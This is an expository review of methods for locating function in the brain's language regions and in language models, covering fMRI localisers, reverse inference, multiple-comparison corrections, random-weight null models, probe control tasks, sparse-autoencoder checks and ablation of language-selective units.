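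The criticism applies to the 2012 study because its sentences carried meaning and were also easier to remember than the nonwords. For example, a hypothetical voxel's signal might rise by 0.3 for meaningful language and by 0.3 for a difficult task.

| Condition | Sentences | Nonwords | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a memory test | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reading only | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

If a voxel responds to both meaning and difficulty, the two effects cancel when the localiser includes the memory test, and the voxel counts as neither a language voxel nor a multiple-demand voxel. The localiser would exclude voxels that combine both functions, and the remaining voxels would make the region look more specialised than it is. A factorial design that varied meaning and difficulty separately would reveal the excluded voxels.

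The study of 52 people comes close to such a design, because one condition was reading with no other task. The same voxels preferred sentences in that condition and in the one with a memory test. If mixed voxels were common, many more voxels should have preferred sentences when there was no memory test. Mixed voxels are therefore probably uncommon, although a group of neurons much smaller than a voxel could still combine both functions undetected.

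Cells and responses suit different purposes. Someone who wants to measure how the brain processes grammar should use a localiser, because a mask of area 44 from an atlas will cover language and multiple-demand voxels in proportions that vary from person to person. Someone who wants to compare the human region with a monkey's, or to know which receptors it contains, needs the histology. (The localiser has another advantage in that researchers can apply it to systems without any cortex, and they have since used the same comparison of sentences and nonwords on language models.)

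### Is the language network a natural kind?

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, make the stronger claim that the language areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes form a natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world rather than one people adopt for convenience. These areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, during both understanding and production. Damage to them in adulthood causes aphasia. Their activity rises and falls together, and they respond little to other kinds of thinking.

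The claim does not require sharp borders, and the three are open to gradual transitions between the language areas and their neighbours. It is a weaker claim about anatomy than it may seem, because a network can be a real functional group even if the cells do not change at its edge.

Linda Drijvers, Steven Small and Jeremy Skipper objected in a published letter, *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025). They call the localiser circular because researchers define the network by its response to language, then test whether the same regions are selective for language. They also argue that the network appears only after averaging over many voxels and many different linguistic processes, each of which involves the whole brain. On their account, the supposed language areas are mainly hubs, well-connected regions that coordinate changing sets of other regions and so are active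 in most language tasks.

The charge of circularity is only partly right. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher avoided statistical circularity by using separate data to select voxels and to measure their responses. The lack of a response to arithmetic is a real finding, because a voxel that responds more to sentences than to nonwords could also respond to arithmetic. The selection did make this result somewhat more likely, because it excluded voxels that respond strongly to difficulty, but the results from plain reading make that a small concern.

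Researchers can also find the network without using language to define it. Cory Shain and Fedorenko analysed scans from nearly 1,200 people who did a variety of tasks, according to Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain's Language Network*. They grouped regions whose activity rose and fell together. They reliably found a tightly connected network within individual brains, in the places that earlier work had linked to language, as Stanford University reports in *Potential language-specific brain network identified*. This answers the complaints about circularity and about averaging across people. It does not rule out hubs, since a search for shared activity should find well-connected regions.

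Part of the objection still stands, because a region elsewhere in the brain could also process language even if Broca's region is selective for it. The localiser finds regions that respond more to sentences on average, so it would miss a region that responded to only one grammatical construction. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev accept that other networks take part when people follow a story or work out what a speaker intends, but count them as separate from language because they also work without it. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much of understanding a conversation should count as language, which brain scans can't settle.

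The name "Broca's area" makes the literature harder to follow because it refers to different regions. In 2012, Fedorenko and colleagues used it for areas 44 and 45 together, including the language island. In the 2024 review, they use it for a region that plans speech movements and lies outside the language network. When Fedorchenko overlaid the new maps with recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, activity related to producing syllables lay mostly in the premotor cortex, with limited overlap with 44a and 44p. The alignment was visual and approximate, but it suggests that even the speech-planning region may lie largely outside areas 44 and 45.

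### Reasoning from an active area to a function

Researchers often see an unexpected response in Broca's region and conclude that the volunteers were using language, perhaps by talking to themselves. Russell Poldrack examined this kind of reasoning, called reverse inference, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). An ordinary experiment shows that an area becomes active when people use a function. Reverse inference infers the function from the activity, which would be logically valid only if nothing else activated the area.

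It can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem shows how much:

P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) / P(active)

Here P(language) is the prior, the probability assigned before looking at the scan that the task engages language. P(active) is the probability of activity whether or not the task engages language. To estimate the other quantities, Poldrack searched BrainMap, a database of published results, for activity within a cube 20 mm wide centred roughly on area 44. The database then held 3,222 comparisons between conditions.

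| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two shares, 19.1 / 8.5, or about 2.3. Activity in the cube should multiply the odds of language by this factor. If language was as likely as not beforehand, the odds rise from 1 to 2.3, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

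The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Across the database, 27 per cent of comparisons concerned language, and using that as the prior raises the probability only to 45 per cent. The counts give the same figure, since 166 of the 365 comparisons with activity in the cube were about language. With a prior of 10 per cent, activity raises the probability to 20 per cent. Researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the function, which is when the prior is low and the conclusion is weakest.

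A lack of activity in the cube is even less informative. It occurred in about 81 per cent of the language comparisons and 92 per cent of the others, so with an even prior it lowers the probability that a comparison involved language only from 50 to 47 per cent.

For a Bayes factor of 10, the cube would have to be active in 85 per cent of language comparisons instead of 19, or in 1.9 per cent of other comparisons instead of 8.5. Some of the shortfall probably arises because studies in the database are grouped under broad headings such as "language", and a task under another heading may still involve silent speech. The data also depend on which responses researchers chose to publish.

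The size of the cube matters too. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Probability of language from an even prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 82% |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 71% |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 70% |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 63% |

Smaller cubes gave stronger evidence, as expected if language voxels lie among voxels with other functions. The 20 mm cube was centred near area 44 but must have included a good deal of other tissue, because its volume is 8,000 mm³ and the left area 44 averages about 2,600 mm³ in Fedorchenko's ten brains. The figure for the 4 mm cube is the least certain, because that cube has less than a hundredth of the volume of the 20 mm cube and will have included far fewer responses. Poldrack also centred every cube on a point that an earlier study had found active in two kinds of language processing, which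 may have favoured the smallest cube.

Shrinking the cube can't solve the problem entirely, because the language island's position varies from person to person and a small cube in a fixed place will miss it in many of them. A localiser can find the island in each person. If a volunteer's own language voxels in area 45 become active during a new task, that is probably much better evidence of language than activity somewhere in Poldrack's cube, since those voxels did not respond more when arithmetic, memory or the Stroop task became harder. We can't calculate how much better from the 2012 results, because they give the average size of responses in seven tasks, and calculating a Bayes factor requires the share of tasks, across a wide range, in which the voxels are active.

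## Positive findings in a dead salmon and in untrained networks

With Poldrack's calculation, we start from an active area and infer what its activity means. But an analysis can also report activity where there is none. One way to find out how often this happens is to analyse something that cannot have the function, such as a dead fish or an untrained neural network.

### The salmon in the scanner

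In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon, about 18 inches long, in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Their conference poster describes 15 photographs, each shown for 10 seconds, with 12 seconds of rest after each. The later journal version describes 48 photographs in 12 blocks of four, but the threshold and the main result are the same.

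"Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon" compared the signal while the salmon was shown photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three. Sixteen voxels passed, including an 81 mm³ cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

With 8,064 tests, a threshold of 0.001 should let through about eight voxels by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or 99.97 per cent. Sixteen is twice the expected number, but this is not very surprising because false positives tend to come in groups. Neighbouring voxels share noise, especially after the 8 mm smoothing that the team applied.

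The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers of 768 neurons in its standard version. Suppose someone tests each neuron for a correlation with some property of the text and accepts p < 0.05. Even if no neuron has anything to do with the property, the expected number of hits is

12 × 768 × 0.05 = 9,216 × 0.05 ≈ 460

There are two common ways to correct for this. The first limits the probability of even one false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which anatomists also use when they test for borders, is of this kind and here lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 9,216, or about 0.000005. The second limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the hits. In the usual version, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

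p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

where k is the rank, m is the number of tests and q is the share they will tolerate. That result and all those ranked above it count as hits. For the salmon's 16 voxels to pass together at q = 0.05, the largest of their p-values would have to be no more than 0.0001, ten times stricter than the original threshold. Bennett and colleagues applied corrections of both kinds, and no voxels survived, even when they relaxed the limits to 25 per cent.

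Every major software package already included corrections for multiple comparisons, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI papers published in five journals in 2008, and by their counts 143 of 490 (29 per cent) used no correction. Many researchers relied instead on a stricter p-value threshold and a minimum cluster size, which together offer little protection. Simulations had already shown that a threshold of p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels finds clusters in pure noise almost every time.

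### False positives in standard fMRI software

Some corrections also turned out to be unreliable. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains a popular one, cluster-based inference. Noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a threshold than one, so a large cluster can be significant even if none of its voxels would be on its own. The software has to estimate how large a cluster can arise from noise, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how smooth the noise is.

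In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund and colleagues tested those assumptions by analysing scans of people at rest as if they had been doing a task. Only about 5 per cent of the analyses should have found an effect at the usual threshold, but several common software packages produced effects more often. A commentary by Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols answered critics of the task designs they had imposed on the resting scans and examined more designs.

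It is unclear how quickly practice changed. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correction. However, *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41 per cent of 241 studies published from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. That is higher than the 29 per cent for 2008, though the two counts covered different papers. After 2016, many researchers adopted stricter thresholds for forming clusters, or permutation tests, which estimate the noise by shuffling the condition labels in the real data.

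### Sentiment in a network with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent of the salmon experiment. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. In each layer they averaged the activations over the words of each sentence and extracted the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. A probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations) also predicted sentiment better than chance.

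The team does not expect the individual correlations to remain significant after a correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because an untrained network's activations depend on the text, whereas nothing in the salmon responded to the photographs. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations even when the weights are random, and a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews.

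A statistical correction can't solve this problem. With 300 sentences, a single test at p < 0.05 requires a correlation of about 0.11, and a Bonferroni correction for 9,216 neurons raises this to about 0.26. Suppose a neuron with random weights responds to "terrible", which gives it a true correlation of 0.1 with sentiment. With 300 sentences it would probably fail both tests, but with 10,000 the corrected threshold falls to about 0.05 and it would pass easily. More data would weaken the evidence for a false positive in the salmon, but it strengthens the evidence for this neuron's correlation. That correlation is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to work out sentiment.

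### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes. The examples in the table use the contract neuron and the sentiment probe.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | A neuron correlates with contracts by luck, or only in one sample of texts | Correction for multiple tests, more data, reported uncertainty |
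| Misspecification | Even the best single direction separates contracts from other texts poorly | Reporting the remaining error, allowing other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or fewer admissible explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment, and a researcher concludes that the network computes it | Comparison with a null model |

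A correction for multiple tests removes only one source of estimation error. The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed, so the correction should remove the spurious correlations but does not remove the probe's accuracy. The team regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because neither a correction nor a null model can distinguish between explanations that fit the same network equally well.

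### Testing against a null model

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question, which researchers analyse in the same way as the real one. For a trained network, the obvious null model is the same network with random weights. The test that the team proposes has three steps. Researchers first apply their method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then apply the same method to B networks with random weights. Finally, they count how many of the random networks score at least as well:

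p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or 0.08. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them match.

The team compared a trained BERT with 100 random versions, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes predicted sentiment much better than guessing in every layer of the trained network. But they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks in any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

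A third experiment tested whether probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. The team kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, and randomised the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network. Training the layers therefore helps, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

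The test still needs a correction if researchers run it many times. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.0042, but the smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is 0.0099. Reaching the threshold would take at least 239 random networks, and correcting for 9,216 neurons would take more than 184,000. A simple alternative is to compare the best neuron in the trained network with the best neuron in each random one. This is a single test, and it accounts for the search because researchers search every network in the same way.

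### Control tasks, an earlier version of the idea

A trained network may have learned something even if a probe scores no higher on it than on a random network. If random layers preserve enough information about the words, a probe can learn to compute the answer from them, so the two networks may get the same score for different reasons.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, an earlier language model, with probes that labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. To measure how much a probe could learn by itself, they added a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. For example, "run" might always be labelled an adjective and "the" a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

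Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This is different from the selectivity of a voxel. The table shows accuracy in per cent for probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
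| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real labels about equally well. But the largest one learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although it also memorised many of the random labels.

They also compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained layer that received the same word vectors. With the larger probe, accuracy on the real labels was 97.0 per cent for the trained layer and 97.1 per cent for the untrained one, so this measure alone showed no benefit from training. On the random labels, accuracy was 88.2 per cent for the trained layer and 95.5 per cent for the untrained one. Individual words were harder to recognise in the trained layer, but the probe predicted their parts of speech just as well,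 so it probably relied on something the network had learned.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb, and may leave a fairly trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so a small gap between it and accuracy on the real task doesn't prove that the probe alone learned the real task. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, presents them as a baseline for probes.

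A random network and a control task are most useful together. If a probe is no more accurate on the trained network than on random ones, its accuracy is not evidence of learning. Higher accuracy on the trained network shows that training made the property easier to read, but not that the network uses the property, since probes can also detect information that doesn't affect the output.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

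Probes look for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for directions without being told what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, often tens of thousands, and z₁ to zₘ are their strengths. For any one word, all but a few of the strengths are zero. Researchers then examine the texts in which a direction is active and label it based on what they find.

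Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) A separate language model described what activated each of 100 sampled directions. A direction counted as interpretable if this model could then use the description to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones.

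In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by researchers at Anthropic that such scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a fresh random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random versions still had a consistent vector for each word, which therefore seems to be enough to produce directions that look meaningful, even if no layer has learned anything.

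The directions were not equally rich, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on word i. A direction that is active only on "contract" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks it stayed low, because most directions responded to one word or a few.

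This is only a rough measure of abstraction (a direction that responded to eight unrelated words would also score 3), but it revealed a difference that the interpretability scores had missed. The result means that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained network, though Heap and colleagues do not claim that they find nothing. The result may be specific to language, where single words already correspond to concepts. An earlier study of chess-playing networks found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

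### Stronger baselines in 2026

Later work has mostly reinforced this criticism. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the autoencoder's directions at random values. In a milder version, they let each direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above (1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular).

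| Test | Fully trained | Best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the baselines look more random than they are. A limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any unrelated target, so the milder version can still learn a lot. The version with completely fixed directions did clearly worse at reconstruction, at 0.58, and at changing facts, at 0.57 to 0.62. It matched the trained autoencoder at reading concepts in at least one setting, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, one will often fit a concept by chance, which is the multiple-comparisons problem again.

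Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the 3,200, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

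In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six common quality measures and found that two failed basic checks. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained for longer. One of them also ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the known directions of artificial data, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure tested whether the directions could identify properties in 113 datasets, up from five in an older version. Even this measure separated similar autoencoders poorly, so the shortage of good null models is only part of the problem.

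### Why brain researchers can't build the same null

Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can replace them with random ones and repeat an analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some null models take no more compute than running the network once. Researchers can also choose which weights to randomise. Randomising all of them tests whether a result depends on training, while keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers tests whether the layers add anything beyond the embeddings. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block. A partly trained copy can show when the result appeared during training.

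Brain researchers have no equivalent of an untrained network. To test the fusiform face area this way, they would have to scramble the connections in a volunteer's brain and repeat the scan. A dead salmon has no blood flow or neural activity, so scanning one can reveal errors caused by scanner noise but not those caused by real responses that the researcher has misunderstood. Resting scans are a better null because they include a living brain's own fluctuations, and shuffled labels use the same scans as the study itself. But both remove the link between the task and the signal, so neither can show how a visual system with the same anatomy would respond to photographs of faces if it had never learned anything.

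In the brain, researchers have to change the pictures instead, comparing faces with bodies or with scrambled images that share some simple visual properties. Each comparison excludes one alternative explanation. Randomising a network's weights excludes every explanation based on what the architecture and the input can produce without training, including those nobody has thought of.

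## The brain scanner's language test applied to language models

Besides randomising a network's weights, researchers can switch off any part of it to see which abilities fail. They call this ablation, and they cannot do it to a healthy volunteer's brain. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) combined ablation with the localiser that picks out the language regions around Broca's area. They found the parts of language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words, then switched those parts off.

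Language models have no tissue to stain, so histology can't show whether the test found the right parts. Researchers have instead checked whether damaging those parts spares other abilities, whether the test finds the same parts with new sentences or different materials, and whether those parts also rank as important by another measure.

### From 480 stimuli to a list of units

A transformer passes text through a stack of blocks. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each block outputs a list of numbers, and AlKhamissi and colleagues treat each position in that list as a unit. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 blocks with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units in total. Each block adds its result to its input, so a unit's value largely carries over to the same position in the next block.

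The procedure has six steps:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, the same materials that neuroscientists use in the scanner.
2. Record every unit's activation at the last token of each item, and take its absolute value.
3. For each unit, compare the 240 values for sentences with the 240 for non-words, using Welch's t-test.
4. Rank the units by t and keep the top 1 per cent.
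5. Set those units to zero and measure how far the model's scores on language tests fall.
6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, and average three such draws.

The test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average absolute activations for sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. A high t means that the difference is large compared with the scatter.

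*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reuses the procedure and describes the absolute-value step explicitly. This step affects which units qualify. A unit at −6 for sentences and −2 for non-words counts as preferring sentences, because 6 is larger than 2. A unit at +3 for sentences and −3 for non-words separates the two perfectly, but the localiser misses it because its absolute values are equal.

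Sentences and non-words also differ in their tokens, not only in grammar and meaning. Language models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every item off at twelve tokens, which must have removed the end of many non-word strings. A unit could prefer sentences just because their tokens are familiar.

### What the models lost

AlKhamissi and colleagues located language units in 18 models with up to 13 billion weights, and removed them from ten of those models. They used three sets of tests. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding, such as judging the sentiment of a text. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table gives averages over the ten models, in per cent.

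| Units removed | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| 0.125%, most language-selective | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| 0.125%, random | 80.4 | 82.5 | 56.2 |
| 1%, most language-selective | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| 1%, random | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

Four of the ten models fell below 54 per cent on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50 per cent, when they lost the top 1 per cent of units. One of the damaged models continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When 0.125 per cent of units were removed, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the drop in score divided by the standard deviation) of 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones.

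The effect varied a great deal between models. At the 0.125 per cent level, Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, lost only 46 units, but its average over the three tests fell from 69.7 to 45.4. Llama-3.1-8B lost 163 units, and its average fell only from 77.1 to 75.4.

On new material, the selected units also responded most to sentences and less to scrambled words, arithmetic and computer code, much as the brain's language regions do. Small sets of these units predicted activity in volunteers' language regions better than random sets did. In both brain datasets, that advantage was no longer significant when the sets contained 0.5 per cent or more of units, so it offers little support for treating the top 1 per cent as a distinct network.

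### Why the top 1 per cent always exists

For this version of Llama 3, step 4 returns 1,310 units whether or not any of them are selective. If every unit responded identically to sentences and non-words, noise alone would push about 1,310 of them above t = 2.3. The researcher therefore chooses the size of the "language network", which can't be compared with the size of anything in the brain.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the top 5 per cent of units within each module of the network. That rule finds "grammar units" in every module, so it cannot show whether grammar is concentrated in some modules.

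A significance test only partly solves this problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated an index for each layer, counting only units that remained significant after a false discovery correction, though they chose which units to remove by rank. But with 480 items, even a tiny difference can be significant, and many units in an untrained network would probably pass the test too, as many did for sentiment in the random BERT.

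Ablation is a better guard against noise, because removing units selected by chance should do no more harm than removing random ones. Removing the language units did far more harm, so they clearly matter for something, though it is less clear that they matter for language in particular.

### Outlier neurons

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) propose another explanation for the damage. Language models contain a few outlier neurons, whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer. Models depend on these neurons so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. If the localiser selects outliers, removing them would damage every ability, and a researcher who ran only language tests would see only the loss of language.

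They also object to setting units to zero. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so this can put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Performance may then fall because of the unusual state and not because the units' contribution is lost.

Hanna and colleagues argue that outliers are easy for the localiser to select because their activations are large. This is only partly right, because t divides the difference by the scatter. The three invented units below all get the same t from 240 sentences and 240 non-words.

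| Unit | Sentences | Non-words | Standard deviation | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 20 times larger throughout | 24 | 20 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Large and steady | 20.4 | 20.0 | 1 | 4.4 |

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. The steady unit is more worrying because it prefers sentences by only 2 per cent, yet setting it to zero removes its entire activation, including what it contributes to other tasks. The localiser could select an outlier because of such a small preference.

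Some of AlKhamissi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, including the collapse of Gemma-2B after losing 46 units. In the same model, removing 184 random units barely changed the average score (68.9), but removing 368 lowered it to 60.3. A single random draw that included a critical unit could produce such a drop. In GPT2-XL, an older model from OpenAI, the average fell more steadily, from 71.0 to 68.9, 65.0, 62.8 and 58.0, as the share of language units removed rose from 0.125 to 1 per cent. This decline is harder to explain by a few outliers, though they could lie anywhere in the ranking.

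Kryvosheieva and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *The LLM Language Network*, come closest to a reply. They applied the localiser to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from BLiMP in seven models, separately for each of its 67 grammatical phenomena. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them ungrammatical, split this material in two and ran the localiser on each part. If the localiser selected outliers regardless of the labels, it should have selected the same units both times. Only 1.03 per cent of the units matched, about what chance would give.

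This shows, as the formula implies, that a unit's size alone does not get it selected. It does not exclude the steady unit in the table, which has a small but real preference and so would qualify with the true labels but drop out when they were shuffled.

The researchers also tried replacing the selected units' activations with an average value instead of zero. Accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for random units. With zeros, the drops were 7.6 and 1.7 points respectively. But they describe the replacement value as an average over all units in all layers, and in five of the seven models it was almost exactly zero. An outlier unit whose activation is normally near 20 would have lost nearly all of it either way.

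The sets of units found for different phenomena are some evidence against the objection. If the same outliers were always responsible, the sets should overlap heavily, but some pairs of phenomena shared almost no units, and no unit appeared in all 67 sets. However, one unit in a Gemma model appeared in 52 of them. Ablation also did the most damage in that model, reducing accuracy by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. A useful test would be to remove only that unit and see what else fails.

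Outliers probably explain some of the damage in some models. To find out how much, researchers could compare the language units with random units that have equally large activations. Hanna and colleagues recommend another method, activation patching, which replaces each unit's value with the one it takes on a different sentence.

### Damage that spares other abilities

Selective damage is the strongest evidence that a part has a particular function. Some people with aphasia can still do arithmetic, so the tissue they lost cannot be necessary for thinking in general. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not show the equivalent in a language model because, as they acknowledge, a model that has lost its language units cannot understand a question and so fails every task presented in words.

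One way around this is to compare two kinds of verbal material. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts ordinary grammar, which depends on how words group into phrases, with artificial rules based on word order. Removing the top 1 per cent of neurons for ordinary English grammar selectively reduced accuracy on invented-word sentences that followed the ordinary kind of grammar. Removing an outlier neuron that everything depends on should have reduced accuracy on both kinds of grammar, and familiarity with the words cannot explain a loss on invented ones.

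A comparison with random neurons alone is weaker evidence, even when the difference is large. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), removing neurons selected for adjectives changed the part of speech of the output in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for random neurons. These figures show that the selected neurons matter, but to show that they matter specifically for adjectives, one would also need evidence that removing them has little effect on nouns and verbs.

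Localisers for other abilities have done worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more from neuroscience. One compares stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map, to locate theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. The other compares hard sums with easy ones, to find a counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network. The table shows average scores for ten models before and after they lost 1 per cent of their units.

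| Test | Intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| Beliefs in stories (ToMi) | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On average, removing theory-of-mind units did no more harm than removing random ones. But AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised units for mathematics in three of the ten models and for theory of mind in four. This is weak evidence, because some models would probably fit the prediction by chance.

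Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also take images. The models had 3 to 90 billion weights. The study used three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics. Removing the top-ranked 1 per cent of units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. Removing units found by the arithmetic localiser also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing those found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

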